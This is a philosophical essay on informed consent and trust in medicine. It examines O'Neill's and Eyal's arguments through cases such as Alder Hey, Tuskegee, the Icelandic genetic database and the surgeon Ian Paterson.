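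O'Neill's remark that requests for consent may be "ethically bogus" applies even when nobody lies. Her examples are requests to choose among incomprehensible options, to evaluate proposals whose structure is wholly opaque, and to fill in relentlessly detailed forms. An honest hospital could hand a patient forty pages of accurate text and ask her to sign at the end. O'Neill calls such a request bogus because it presents a choice to someone who is in no position to make it. The background she has in mind therefore includes both honest staff and institutions that ask patients manageable questions.

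Her remark applies to permission, not refusal. An untrustworthy hospital can make the gallbladder patient's consent worthless, but if she refuses the operation, the surgeon still may not perform it. This holds even if she refuses because she has misunderstood the leaflet or because someone has lied to her, though the surgeon should then correct the mistake.

### Hearts and "tissue"

O'Neill illustrates opacity with a scandal at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that staff there had routinely removed organs from dead children, frequently without consent. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill says the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs consist of tissue.

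Neil Manson, Onora O'Neill's co-author on the waiver account, returned to the problem in his essay *Informed consent and referential opacity* (2013). According to *Reading Onora O'Neill*, Stilz's (2014) review of the collection that contains the essay, Manson describes parents who agreed to the removal, storage and use of their dead babies' "tissue". The surgeons took the word to include hearts and other organs, but the parents didn't, and would have refused if they had.

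This is probably not a case of opacity, which arises when someone agrees to one proposition without seeing that another follows from it. "We may take some tissue" doesn't imply "we may take the heart", so parents who read the form that way had missed no implication. "We may take any tissue" does imply it, but on Manson's description the parents never agreed to that. They and the surgeons understood the same word differently. A clearer form would have prevented this misunderstanding, unlike opacity, which no form can prevent.

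The case gives better support to the dependence argument. The hospital chose the word, and the parents had no practical way to find out what the surgeons took it to mean or what happened in the mortuary. *AB & Ors v Leeds Teaching Hospital NHS Trust*, an English judgment of 2004, traces the parents' later lawsuits to the public inquiries and to the outcry after a Professor Anderson disclosed what hospitals had been doing. Parents could not have learned this by rereading the consent form. The form's wording made no difference to parents whom the hospital never asked or whose wishes it ignored.

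Stilz reports that O'Neill infers from opacity that consent may be merely a procedural device and not a fundamental ethical notion. That doesn't follow from opacity alone. Even if a patient consents to very little when she signs a form, her say over what she does consent to may still matter a great deal.

### Risks the patient knows about

In 2001 O'Neill wrote that a patient may consent to an operation without seeing even its likely consequences as something she has consented to. This seems too lenient towards the patient. Suppose the surgeon tells the gallbladder patient that about one person in 300 suffers a bile duct injury, and she understands this and goes ahead. If the injury then happens despite good care, it would be odd for her to complain that she never agreed to that risk.

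O'Neill's later version of the argument is more careful. She says that consent to a cause does not extend to its effect when the patient does not know the two are linked. A patient who has discussed the risks with her surgeon knows about the link. Similarly, a woman who understands what a positive result on the genetic test would mean, and still asks for her result, has agreed to hear bad news if there is any.

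The surgical patient accepted an operation with a known risk of injury, so the surgeon doesn't wrong her if that injury happens despite his care. But she did not agree to the injury itself, and her consent would not excuse a surgeon who damaged her bile duct on purpose. Critics are therefore right that consent to a known risk covers more than O'Neill's 2001 wording suggests, but it doesn't mean the patient has authorised every bad outcome.

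The objection also does not refute the dependence argument. The patient knows about the risk because the surgeon told her, and she accepted a risk of one in 300 because he gave that figure. If his own patients suffer the injury ten times as often, she has not accepted the risk she actually faces.

### How much does she need to understand?

A different reply is that O'Neill worries too much about complexity. If a patient need only understand what she is authorising, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds, she can validly agree to things she only partly understands. *Advance research directives* (2021) discusses documents in which people agree to research that may take place after they have lost the capacity to decide. Because nobody can tell them much about the studies when they agree, the paper sets out a more radical option, which is to separate the validity of consent entirely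 from how much the patient understands.

On that proposal, consent is a declaration, like resigning from a job. When someone resigns, her words change her position at once, however well she has thought it through. A patient's consent likewise changes what the surgeon may do, and it removes a bystander's duty or right to stop him.

O'Neill can accept much of this, since she lets patients decide on limited information as long as they can ask for more. The objection does count against any suggestion that nobody can consent to join a genetic database because nobody can grasp how it works. A donor might understand that researchers will study her genes alongside her medical records, that insurers won't see the results, and that she can withdraw. She might then know enough to consent, even if she knows nothing about how the database encrypts her records.

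But two of the three things the donor understands are promises about what other people will do. The less she has to understand, the more she leaves to the people running the database, so the view that partial understanding is enough depends more on a trustworthy background than the view that consent requires full disclosure. Somebody also has to decide which few facts she should hear. Treating consent as a declaration doesn't avoid the problem either, because a resignation that a manager obtained by fraud hardly settles whether the employee should go.

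### Public agreement and the Icelandic database

O'Neill's remedy is to ask less of the individual. The public would first decide whether a whole system for collecting, storing, using and disclosing data was acceptable. Each person would then decide whether to take part, and would need to give only limited consent because the public had already judged the system as a whole. Her proposal is tentative and depends on showing that this kind of public agreement is acceptable. In the discussion after the 2003 paper, she applied similar reasoning to old medical data that no longer identify anyone. She thought that, with proper safeguards, general consent should cover their use in later studies, and that insisting on specific consent for each study would be absurd.

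Some evidence suggests that people already decide in roughly this way. *The social licence for research* (2015) examines care.data, a troubled English scheme for using patients' medical records. It reports that people who join studies care less about the details of the consent form than about whether the project as a whole seems legitimate and protects them from risk. They treat the form as a sign that the project deserves their trust. This fits O'Neill's division of labour, but it also suggests a risk, since a badly run project can produce a reassuring form too.

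O'Neill's example of two-stage consent comes from Iceland, where the company deCODE planned to link health records with genetic data and family trees. She mentions it only in footnotes, where she adds that critics had objected to how the public stage was conducted. The individual stage was also flawed. A law that Iceland's parliament passed in December 1998 would have put people's medical records into a central database, which was never built, unless they opted out. For those records, the individual stage therefore consisted largely of silence, which O'Neill does not count as consent. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could keep her dead father's records from being added because they might reveal things about her.

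The dependence argument also applies to the public stage. Voters and members of parliament decide about a system based on how others describe it, and in Iceland the company that stood to profit helped describe it. Unlike a patient in a hospital bed, voters and legislators have help from opposition politicians, journalists and rival scientists, who all have reasons to look for what the description leaves out. But a majority can't give permission on behalf of a person who objects, just as a vote by the hospital's other patients couldn't have authorized the surgeon to operate on Anna Mohr's left ear.

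### Checks that people can use

O'Neill thinks the people in charge of a system of this kind must show that those who gave their data can hold them to account. Popular support isn't enough to justify the system, and neither is experts persuading one another that it works. She wants individuals to have simple, realistic ways to check that what they agreed to happens and what they refused doesn't. Small print that few people can read does not qualify, nor does a complaints procedure that nobody has time to use. She expects that people would rarely use good checks, because knowing that they could would give them reason to trust the institution.

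O'Neill suggests two checks for patients. A patient should have easy access to more detail than the first short account gives, so that she can make sure nobody is deceiving her. She should also be able to withdraw her consent, and know that she can, so that she can make sure nobody is coercing her. She can't reverse the removal of her appendix, but she can stop a course of chemotherapy or leave a trial.

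The ability to withdraw consent is a better check than access to more layers of information. A hospital that lies in its leaflet can also lie in the longer booklet behind it. Extra layers protect a patient against overload and careless omissions, but against deceit only if some of the information comes from someone with no stake in her decision. She can test withdrawal herself by telling the nurse to stop the infusion and seeing whether the nurse stops it.

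That test doesn't work for data, because a donor who asks a database to delete her records can't see whether any copies remain. O'Neill's demand for easy checks is hardest to meet for databases, the main subject of *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024) finds that researchers often don't know whether they have valid consent to reuse the personal data in their archives, and that existing models of consent hardly mention how people can revoke it. If a researcher holding the file can't tell what a donor agreed to, the donor, who signed a form years ago and has probably lost her copy, has little hope of checking whether anyone is keeping to it.

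## Is consent required because it protects trust?

O'Neill thinks consent depends on trustworthy professionals. The trust-promotion argument, which she also uses at times, makes trust depend on consent. Eyal sets it out in four steps:

1. People must trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek medical advice, follow it and take part in research.
2. So it is usually wrong to put that trust at risk.
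3. Coercion, deception, manipulation and other breaches of informed consent put it seriously at risk.
4. So doctors and researchers should meet the usual requirements of informed consent.

Eyal's version of the argument is deliberately simplified. Some of the writers he has in mind follow Kant and others judge actions by their consequences, and he compares his version to a physicist's model of motion that leaves out friction. In this argument, consent matters because of what patients will go on doing if they keep their trust. A different argument starts from the trust a patient has already placed in her doctor, and holds that asking for her consent honours that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that forced treatment by a complete stranger, whom the patient never trusted, seems about as wrong as forced treatment by her own doctor.

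### How a breach could damage trust

Suppose a surgeon removes a woman's gallbladder after she has refused the operation, and the story gets out. Eyal describes several ways this could damage trust. Other patients may avoid the hospital because they fear the same thing will happen to them. If the surgeon also lied to her, they may stop believing what doctors tell them, including good advice. Some will be angry, and people who think a doctor lacks basic decency tend to doubt his competence and good will as well. Asking for consent may also be a ritual that strengthens trust between doctor and patient, and a doctor who skips it would lose that benefit.

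Losing trust in medicine can lead people to avoid it. Eyal cites refusals of the polio and MMR vaccines in rich and poor countries, and research in which patients who felt less involved in decisions were more likely to leave a practice within a year. He also discusses African Americans' distrust of medicine, which has deep historical causes, including the Tuskegee study. That distrust partly explains why fewer African Americans join medical research, donate organs or visit doctors.

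The argument also covers some cases in which consent doesn't protect the patient's health. A doctor who examined a man's testicles by force might do him no medical harm, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the news could badly damage public trust in doctors. The argument explains why consent is required in such cases only if people find out.

### The injection at night

Eyal imagines a patient asleep in hospital late at night, alone in the room and connected to a drip. A nurse could add a powerful drug that the patient has refused. The drug would probably improve his health and his life overall. It wouldn't interact with his other medicines or leave any trace, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. Public trust would almost certainly survive, yet most people think adding the drug would be wrong, regardless of the hour.

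Someone might reply that no law could permit this, because people would learn about it and lose trust in hospitals. Eyal answers that this is a reason for laws that require consent. It doesn't show that the nurse has a moral duty to respect the patient's refusal when nobody will find out.

Dan Wikler suggested a cleverer reply, that doctors should never risk a secret breach because some breaches come to light and make people wonder how many others have stayed hidden. Eyal thinks this proves too much, since it would also imply that a rational but selfish person who needed other people's trust would never cheat them, however good his chances of getting away with it. That is clearly false, because the chance of discovery and the likely damage are sometimes small enough for cheating to benefit him. They may also be small enough for a doctor to do more good than harm by secretly treating a patient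 without consent.

In 2014, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published Eyal's article with commentaries by two of the writers he had discussed, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Sissela Bok. Tännsjö defends consent as a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much pleasure and suffering they produce. According to Roache's editorial for that issue, *Why is informed consent important?*, Tännsjö answers the night-time case by arguing that utilitarian staff wouldn't attempt secret breaches, because they can be sure of promoting trust only if they develop reliable habits of respecting consent.

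This is more convincing than Wikler's reply because it requires only that nurses who calculate the odds at each bedside will do worse than nurses who don't, not that every secret breach is a bad bet. According to Roache, Eyal conceded that utilitarian reasoning gives the right answers in the cases Tännsjö discusses but denied that it accounts for everything people ordinarily believe about consent.

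One such belief, which most people would share, is that a nurse who gave the injection would wrong the man in the bed. Tännsjö can explain why a good nurse would never give it, but the trust-promotion argument implies that a nurse who did would wrong the future patients whose trust she had put at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection. Tännsjö can also appeal to the familiar point that patients usually know their own interests best, but this helps little here because the drug will probably do the patient good.

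### Can patients trust doctors too much?

People who defend informed consent often complain that patients trust doctors too readily. They describe the age of "doctor knows best" as one of excessive faith, and they worry about research volunteers who assume that the investigators mainly want to help them. Eyal infers that there is some best level of trust, and that raising trust is worthwhile only when it is below that level. He sees little evidence that trust is far below it. He notes that O'Neill admits that many people who say they distrust medicine use it regularly.

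Eyal then compares the harm of lost trust with the harm of respecting refusals. Every day, patients go without treatment that would help them because they have refused it. He thinks only something like the near-collapse of medical systems could outweigh that harm, so if imposing care is wrong, it must be for some reason other than protecting trust.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because today's level of trust exists in hospitals that mostly respect refusals. That level is little evidence of how far trust would fall if doctors began to treat competent people by force. The fall might be very large, but defenders of the trust-promotion argument haven't measured it either, and their case for a strict rule depends on its size.

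In *Trust but verify* (2014), Bok agrees with Eyal that the argument fails, and she rejects its first step, although her own example of the deceptive placebo is one of its best illustrations. She thinks patients have every reason for healthy scepticism about health care, and that calling their trust necessary is "an invitation to abuse". Roache reports her saying that many patients consent while remaining somewhat distrustful. Bok still thinks it is usually wrong to endanger trust, because people need it to cooperate, both in medicine and outside it.

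Bok and Eyal also disagree about patients who trust a deceitful doctor. Bok sees no value in such trust. Eyal replies that nearly all trust has some social value, if only because it makes society more stable and patients more likely to follow advice. He accepts, though, that misplaced trust often does more harm than good.

### Do consent procedures raise or lower trust?

Eyal also suspects that consent procedures can reduce the trust they are supposed to protect. A doctor who says "Don't trust me: you decide!" invites the patient to check her work, which may make her more trustworthy but also suggests that her work needs checking. Full disclosure can also alarm patients. A surgeon might have to tell his patient that an experimental operation would make him rich and launch his career. His honesty should perhaps reassure her, but she can't be sure he isn't hiding something worse. She may also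 remember the conflict of interest long after she has forgotten who told her about it.

Forms can have a similar effect when patients are already suspicious. In interviews that Eyal cites, African American participants said the consent document existed to protect hospitals and doctors, and one believed that signing it meant giving up all legal rights. O'Neill noticed something like this in public life, writing in 2001 that mistrust had grown almost as fast as the structures meant to hold people to account.

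Eyal leaves the overall effect for empirical researchers to settle. Some of the better evidence concerns doctors' financial ties. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) studied an American law that made public what drug and device companies pay doctors. The government released the first national figures in September 2014, but Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already published their own. The researchers surveyed adults around the time of the release and again two years later, then compared changes in those three states with changes in the rest of the country among the 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor.

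Relative to the comparison states, people's trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points, on a scale from 5 to 25 where the average had been 20.5. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. Both changes are small, and only 144 of the respondents lived in the comparison states. But Kanter and colleagues found the decline regardless of whether people knew that their own doctor had received payments, so some patients probably lost trust in doctors who had taken nothing. The study measured the effect of a public database and the news about it, and a doctor's own explanation might have a different effect. Earlier studies of doctors who disclosed such ties found more trust in some cases and less in others.

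*Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* (Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski, 2026), a Polish online survey of 1,057 people, found a similar but weaker pattern. Those who had seen a drug company's logo or met a sales representative in a doctor's office trusted doctors slightly less (by about 0.14 and 0.15 standard deviations, respectively). Those who had received a free sample trusted them slightly more. The survey can't show whether the marketing or the difference in trust came first, and wary patients may be more likely to notice logos. Ignorance may even increase trust, since the 2024 review *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship* links higher trust to not knowing how one's doctor is paid.

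When asked directly, most people say that information and consent would make them more trusting. In *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, published in July 2026, 275 of 361 respondents (76%) said that access to information about how researchers use their health data would increase their trust. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* cites an American study in which 75% said that giving consent to each specific use of their biological samples would increase their trust. But these answers are predictions, and people may be wrong about how they would react to a long list of uses.

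Interviews suggest that how staff ask for consent matters a great deal. In *Factors affecting trust in clinical trials conduct*, a 2023 study in Ghana, one person described fieldworkers who couldn't answer questions and told the person's spouse to just read the form and sign it. Ghanaians interviewed for *Strategies to build trust in the conduct of clinical trials* (2025) thought better training in consent would improve trust. An American researcher quoted in *Barriers and facilitators to conducting human subjects research at a safety net* (2025) recalled patients who asked to sign without reading the form or hearing it read, because its legal language made them anxious.

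Some people trust researchers before they consent, so their consent can hardly have created that trust. In *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* (2007), women who donated their placentas often signed without reading all the material because they trusted the researcher in front of them. Patients in *Potential research participants' use of information during the consent process* (2020) gave similar reasons for ignoring information about their trial. These participants might still have objected if nobody had asked for their consent. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a 2025 review, reports warnings that waiving consent could damage public trust in trials that test treatments in ordinary care.

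None of this directly tests the argument's third step, which is about breaches of consent. To test that, researchers would have to compare patients who gave consent with similar patients who learned that doctors had treated them without it. The evidence suggests that a badly run consent procedure can reduce trust, as can news about doctors' conflicts of interest, but not that people would trust doctors more if doctors stopped asking for consent.

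### Facts a patient could look up

Even if trust is as important as the argument claims, it may not require doctors to tell patients very much. Eyal argues that trust and trustworthiness may need only easy access to the facts. If patients can easily demand an investigation that can lead to severe penalties, doctors have a strong reason not to abuse them. Patients can rely on that deterrent without reading anything, just as a bank's customers benefit from an audit report they never open.

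The gallbladder patient might still want to know about bile duct injuries before she agrees to surgery. If nobody mentions them, she may not think to ask, and she may go through with an operation she would otherwise have refused. An audit system could protect her from fraud while leaving her in this position. This supports Eyal, because she has lost the chance to make her own decision but may go on trusting the surgeon completely.

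The trust-promotion argument also has the wrong implications for who should decide. Many people with paranoid schizophrenia lack the capacity to make decisions about their treatment, so others often decide for them. Eyal points out that because these patients are unusually distrustful, the argument seems to give doctors more reason to seek consent from them than from other patients. According to Roache, Tännsjö replied that "they are few, we are many": most people would feel safer knowing that doctors would treat them if they became psychotic, and their trust counts for more because there are more of them.

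Eyal answered that most people aren't psychotic and aren't likely to become so, so it's implausible that their trust depends on how doctors treat people who are. This may be too quick, since many people have a relative or friend with a serious mental illness. Eyal gives a better answer in the original article, which is that common sense doesn't make the rules for incapacitated patients depend on how many of them there are. Even if psychosis were common, a man who couldn't understand a proposed treatment still couldn't give informed consent to it.

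Eyal also gives several shorter examples. A hospital may hire openly atheist doctors even if some patients then trust it less. Psychologists who mislead student volunteers about the purpose of an experiment breach informed consent but probably do little damage to trust in medicine. A devout Catholic who expects her faith to weaken during a long illness might prefer a convent hospital where the nuns could override her later wishes. A doctor who honours a patient's mistaken refusal of treatment only to preserve public confidence seems to abandon that patient for the sake of strangers.

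More fundamentally, Eyal argues that medicine needs the public's trust so much partly because doctors may not force people to have check-ups and treatment. If doctors were allowed to, patients would turn up whether or not they trusted anyone. The trust-based argument for consent therefore starts from the premise that some consent is required.

Roache adds that many other things might get people to use medicine effectively, including cash payments, comfortable waiting rooms and celebrity endorsements. Nobody thinks these are as central to medicine as consent. A defender could reply that comfortable waiting rooms do much less for public health than consent does, but then the importance of consent would depend on nobody finding a cheaper or more effective alternative.

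### Trustworthiness instead of trust

A defender might avoid many of these problems by saying that consent is meant to make doctors and hospitals trustworthy, whether or not the public trusts them. O'Neill describes consent requirements as "one aspect of trustworthy institutions". On this version of the argument, it doesn't matter that bigots distrust atheist doctors or that honest disclosure makes some patients nervous.

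Eyal replies that this leaves the original problem unsolved. The argument began with people who avoid doctors, refuse vaccines and stay out of research because they don't trust medicine. If hospitals become more honest and the public doesn't notice, those people will behave as before. O'Neill herself accepts that restoring trust may take more than improvements in trustworthiness. Eyal asks why, if the crisis is real, we shouldn't get people to trust doctors by whatever means work. O'Neill would presumably say that it is wrong to manipulate people into trusting those who don't deserve it. But this ban on manipulation could justify much of informed consent by itself, which would make the appeal to trust unnecessary.

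O'Neill (2002), in *Trust and the limits of consent*, compares undeserved distrust to the misfortune of Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Needless mistrust makes patients anxious and causes trouble for honest professionals, but O'Neill thinks it is worse for people to trust those who will betray them. This gives her a reason to improve institutions before trying to improve their reputations. Eyal's reply still counts against anyone who offers consent as a cure for distrust, and O'Neill sometimes wrote as if it were one, saying that consent can make "a distinctive contribution to the restoration of trust".

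### Do the objections reach O'Neill's own claim?

O'Neill's main claim is that a request for consent may justify nothing unless it has a trustworthy background. This claim concerns what consent presupposes, while most of Eyal's objections concern what consent promotes. Her claim could be true whether the public trusts doctors too much or too little, and whether consent forms reassure or frighten people. The patient with paranoid schizophrenia poses no special difficulty for it, because someone who lacks capacity can't give valid consent even in an excellent hospital. O'Neill can also welcome the point about access to facts, since she recommends a short first account with more detail for anyone who wants it.

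The injection at night is a problem for a different part of O'Neill's view. The patient refused the drug, so there is no consent for a trustworthy background to support. The nurse wrongs him however honest the hospital is, and as in Anna Mohr's case, O'Neill's duties not to deceive or coerce don't fully explain why.

The two claims about trust can also give a surgeon conflicting reasons. If the gallbladder surgeon admits to an alarming record of complications, the woman will trust him less, and judging by Kanter and colleagues' results, news of his record might make other people trust their own doctors less too. That loss of trust is a reason to keep quiet on the trust-promotion argument, at least if his record would otherwise stay secret, but on O'Neill's view he must tell her.

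## When is trust in a professional well placed?

If the gallbladder surgeon admits his record and the patient trusts him less as a result, O'Neill would say nothing has gone wrong. She wants people to trust the professionals who deserve it and refuse the others, rather than to trust professionals more in general. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she said that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to a swindler.

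By O'Neill's tests of honesty, competence and reliability, a skilled surgeon who lies about his results doesn't deserve trust, and neither does an honest one who is badly out of practice. Whether a professional deserves trust can also depend on the task. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that she might trust her family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. *O'Neill 1*, a University of Cambridge summary of her public influence, points out that she asks when we should find people trustworthy and doesn't directly ask what trust is. So she doesn't have to decide whether trust includes a belief in the other person's good will.

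### What polls leave out

In 2007 the polling company Ipsos MORI found that 90% of people in the UK generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while only 18% said the same of journalists. O'Neill thinks figures like these are almost no help to someone deciding whether to have an operation. The pollsters asked about doctors as a class, so respondents had to average over the good and bad doctors they had met and the many they hadn't, but the patient needs to know whether she can trust one particular surgeon. She might sensibly tell a pollster that she trusts doctors and still refuse to go back to one who treated her badly.

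The 90% may also be wrong. O'Neill mocks the idea that 50,000 people who buy a brand of biscuit can't be mistaken. Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she allows that consumer rankings can be useful evidence, but only when a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. Ratings of surgeons don't meet this condition, because neither surgeons nor their patients are standardised.

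O'Neill thinks behaviour is better evidence of trust than answers to pollsters, as long as people have alternatives. Anyone who seriously distrusts tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. A woman with a diseased gallbladder has fewer options, so her turning up for surgery is weak evidence that she trusts the surgeon. She also could not learn from polls or patients' behaviour whether the surgeon is trustworthy.

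It is hard to find out whether a professional is trustworthy, partly because dishonest people hide their dishonesty. False promises work only if people believe them, so a dishonest professional has a strong reason to get right whatever his victims are likely to notice, such as his manner, his confidence and the certificates on his wall. A bad surgeon may have nothing to hide, because he may sincerely believe that he is a good one. His patients are no better off, because sincere reassurance is at least as convincing as fake reassurance.

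### What accountability is for

People who can't judge something directly often find indirect evidence. For example, a shopper who knows nothing about computers can look at the brand and the guarantee. In professional life, much of this evidence comes from accountability, meaning arrangements under which people must answer for how they perform their role. O'Neill's list of these arrangements includes audits, qualifications, inspections, targets and rules about declaring conflicts of interest.

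She thinks these arrangements have two uses. They give professionals an incentive to behave well, because a bad report has unpleasant consequences. They also give outsiders evidence, as when parents read an inspector's report before choosing a school. An arrangement can do one without the other. A confidential review that ended the careers of dangerous surgeons might keep the rest careful, but patients would learn nothing about their own surgeon.

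Audit fails as an incentive when it rewards what is easy to count. If inspectors judge a hospital by its waiting lists, managers have a reason to favour whichever procedures shorten the lists fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Schools judged by their exam results have a similar reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers. O'Neill also complains that record-keeping takes up time doctors could have spent listening to patients.

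Accountability doesn't help outsiders judge whether to trust a professional when they can't use the information it produces. Full reports are long and technical. League tables are easy to read, but only because their compilers make doubtful assumptions, such as that a top grade in one subject is worth the same as a top grade in another. O'Neill's medical example is the consent form, which she treats as one way society holds doctors to account. She recalls American hospital dramas in which one doctor shouts to another, "have you consented her?", as if consenting were something doctors did to patients. A patient who can't follow the form learns nothing from it about whether to trust her doctor, and she might have trusted him more if he had given her a simple, honest explanation.

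O'Neill observes that mistrust grew along with accountability, and infers that we may be using the wrong remedy. This is one of her weaker arguments, because it relies on the kind of poll she has just told us not to rely on, and because the fall in trust might have led people to demand more audits. It works well enough against politicians who promised that audits would restore public trust. Whether audits make professionals behave better is a separate question, and O'Neill says research on it would be far more useful than another survey of attitudes, though also far more difficult.

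Her alternative is "intelligent accountability". Professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, who would report on it. This approach would use fewer standard indicators and rely more on judgement.

### Who checks the checkers?

Patients would then have to trust the people doing the judging. O'Neill raises this problem herself. She describes auditors examining accounts, examiners marking candidates and police investigating crimes, and asks of each, "but are they trustworthy?" She thinks the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. We wouldn't need trust if we had proof, but every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point we have to trust someone.

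A sceptic could say that this makes audit pointless. If the patient can't check either the surgeon or the inspector who vouches for him, she still seems to be trusting someone without being able to tell whether she should.

Checks on a surgeon can overlap, rather than forming the single chain the sceptic pictures, in which each person vouches for the one before. A pathologist examines the tissue he removed, a nurse watches him operate, and another hospital treats the patients who come to it with complications. If two such checks each missed half of all dangerous surgeons, and failed independently, only a quarter would get past both. The patient therefore doesn't need an ultimate guardian whom she can trust completely.

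However, this works only if the checks are independent. O'Neill observes that reading extra copies of the same newspaper adds nothing to a story's credibility. Similarly, if the pathologist or the nurse defers to the surgeon, the patient has fewer checks than she thinks. Personal acquaintance won't usually make up for the missing checks. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) notes that the mechanisms that support trust between two people or in a small community are often unavailable when someone has to trust an institution.

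### Tuskegee

The US Public Health Service had been running the Tuskegee study in Macon County, Alabama, for 40 years when an Associated Press story, which the Online Ethics Center's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study* calls thorough and dramatic, caused a scandal. The government then appointed the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, whose *Report on Charge I* (1973) found no written protocol and no evidence that any of the men had given informed consent. The panel could document only a claim that the 399 men with syphilis had submitted voluntarily to examination, and it pointed out that voluntary submission is not informed consent. The men should have been told that the study put their lives at risk and that they might infect other people.

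The doctors had good reason to know about the danger. Research published in 1932 reported satisfactory results in 85% of treated patients with latent syphilis, the stage without symptoms, but in only 35% of untreated patients. In 1950 a doctor named Wenger wrote of the men, "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives". He concluded that the doctors had a moral obligation to the dead to make the study as good as possible.

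The panel heard conflicting accounts of whether doctors had turned away men who asked for treatment. But letters from 1941 and 1942 show that health officials kept some of the men from getting it. The army had rejected men in the study because their blood tests were positive, and the local draft board had told some of them to start treatment immediately. The board agreed to a request to leave 256 named men off its list of draftees needing treatment. The panel thought the men should have had penicillin by 1953 at the latest, when it was generally available.

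A committee reviewed the study on 6 February 1969, meeting for just over three hours to decide whether it should continue. It advised continuing the study and treating only men with signs of active disease. The advisory panel later complained that lawyers and others from outside medicine had too small a part in the meeting. At the time, the government department responsible for the study was sending guidelines on protecting research subjects to every institution that received its grants.

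The committee members had plenty of medical experience, which is part of what O'Neill asks for in people who hold others to account. But they were not independent enough of the profession they were judging, and apparently they had too little time. The case also supports the ordinary view that the men were wronged because nobody obtained their informed consent. But a rule requiring consent would have helped the men only if someone other than these officials had enforced it, because people who would ask a draft board to leave men untreated could also have written a misleading consent form.

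### Ian Paterson

Many patients of the English breast surgeon Ian Paterson agreed to their operations, as some of the Alder Hey parents had agreed to the removal of "tissue". Paterson worked for the National Health Service (NHS) in Solihull and at two private hospitals now run by Spire. In April 2017 a court convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding, all against private patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

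*Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (James, 2020) collected evidence from 211 patients or their relatives. This was a small proportion of Paterson's patients, since he saw 6,617 at the Spire hospitals alone between 1997 and 2011. He told one woman that she had breast cancer and that it had to come out urgently. Another doctor later apologised to her and explained that she had never had cancer. Another woman learned that Paterson had operated on her without a biopsy when there was nothing wrong with her.

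He also performed what he called cleavage-sparing mastectomies, in which he left breast tissue behind. The Association of Breast Surgery told the inquiry that this was not a recognised operation. More than ten patients said they had consented to a full mastectomy and received this operation instead. About half of those who had the operation found out only when the hospital called them back. Around a third of the NHS patients who gave evidence said they hadn't consented to their treatment at all.

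Some of Paterson's patients tried to check whether they could trust him. One woman, who examined herself regularly and could feel no lump, asked for a second opinion. Paterson said she didn't need one, then relented, but the second opinion turned out to be his own. Another had heard rumours about his methods and asked her family doctor, who spoke highly of him. Many patients found him charming and reassuring, as one would expect from O'Neill's point about masks.

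He was much less successful at hiding from his colleagues. An earlier hospital had suspended him in 1996 after he exposed a patient to harm. Clinicians in Solihull raised serious questions about his surgery in 2003, but his employer, the Heart of England NHS trust, didn't suspend him until 2011. Ian Kennedy, a lawyer who reviewed the trust's response, thought Paterson had performed 42 more of the incomplete mastectomies after being told not to. National inspectors gave the trust their highest rating for 2003 to 2005. A careful patient who looked up the hospital would have found that rating, but it covered an enormous organisation, so she could have learned nothing about her surgeon from it.

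James doubted that more regulation would solve the problem, because there was already plenty of it and people had ignored it. He thought managers tended to look for reassuring patterns in their data. Regulators told him that their improved procedures would probably catch another Paterson, but the clinicians he met thought a similar case could easily happen again. This fits O'Neill's doubts about adding more layers of audit. James did recommend collecting data on each consultant's whole practice, but he said its value would depend on how people analysed the data and whether the public could see it.

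The sociologist Alexis Paton argues in *Ian Paterson denied his patients autonomy. Unfortunately, so do many NHS doctors* that most NHS doctors wrongly believe they are helping patients to make autonomous decisions. Paton's reading of the case differs from O'Neill's but is compatible with it. Paterson wronged his patients by taking decisions that belonged to them. He could do this because they had to rely on what he told them, which is also why asking for their consent didn't protect them.

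### Does this bring back "doctor knows best"?

Critics can reasonably worry that O'Neill's view leads back to paternalism, in which doctors override or bypass patients' choices for the patients' own good, even if the doctors are now better inspected. If patients can check so little, and what matters is that their doctors are trustworthy, it might seem best to find trustworthy doctors and let them decide.

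O'Neill would reject this. She says well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, which includes asking questions and checking the answers. In her account, patients can also refuse treatment, and doctors may not deceive or coerce them. But a doctor can respect these limits and still steer a patient by choosing what to mention.

Something like this happened to Nadine Montgomery, who gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies large. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk. McLellan thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests.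 Montgomery's son was stuck for 12 minutes and was born with cerebral palsy.

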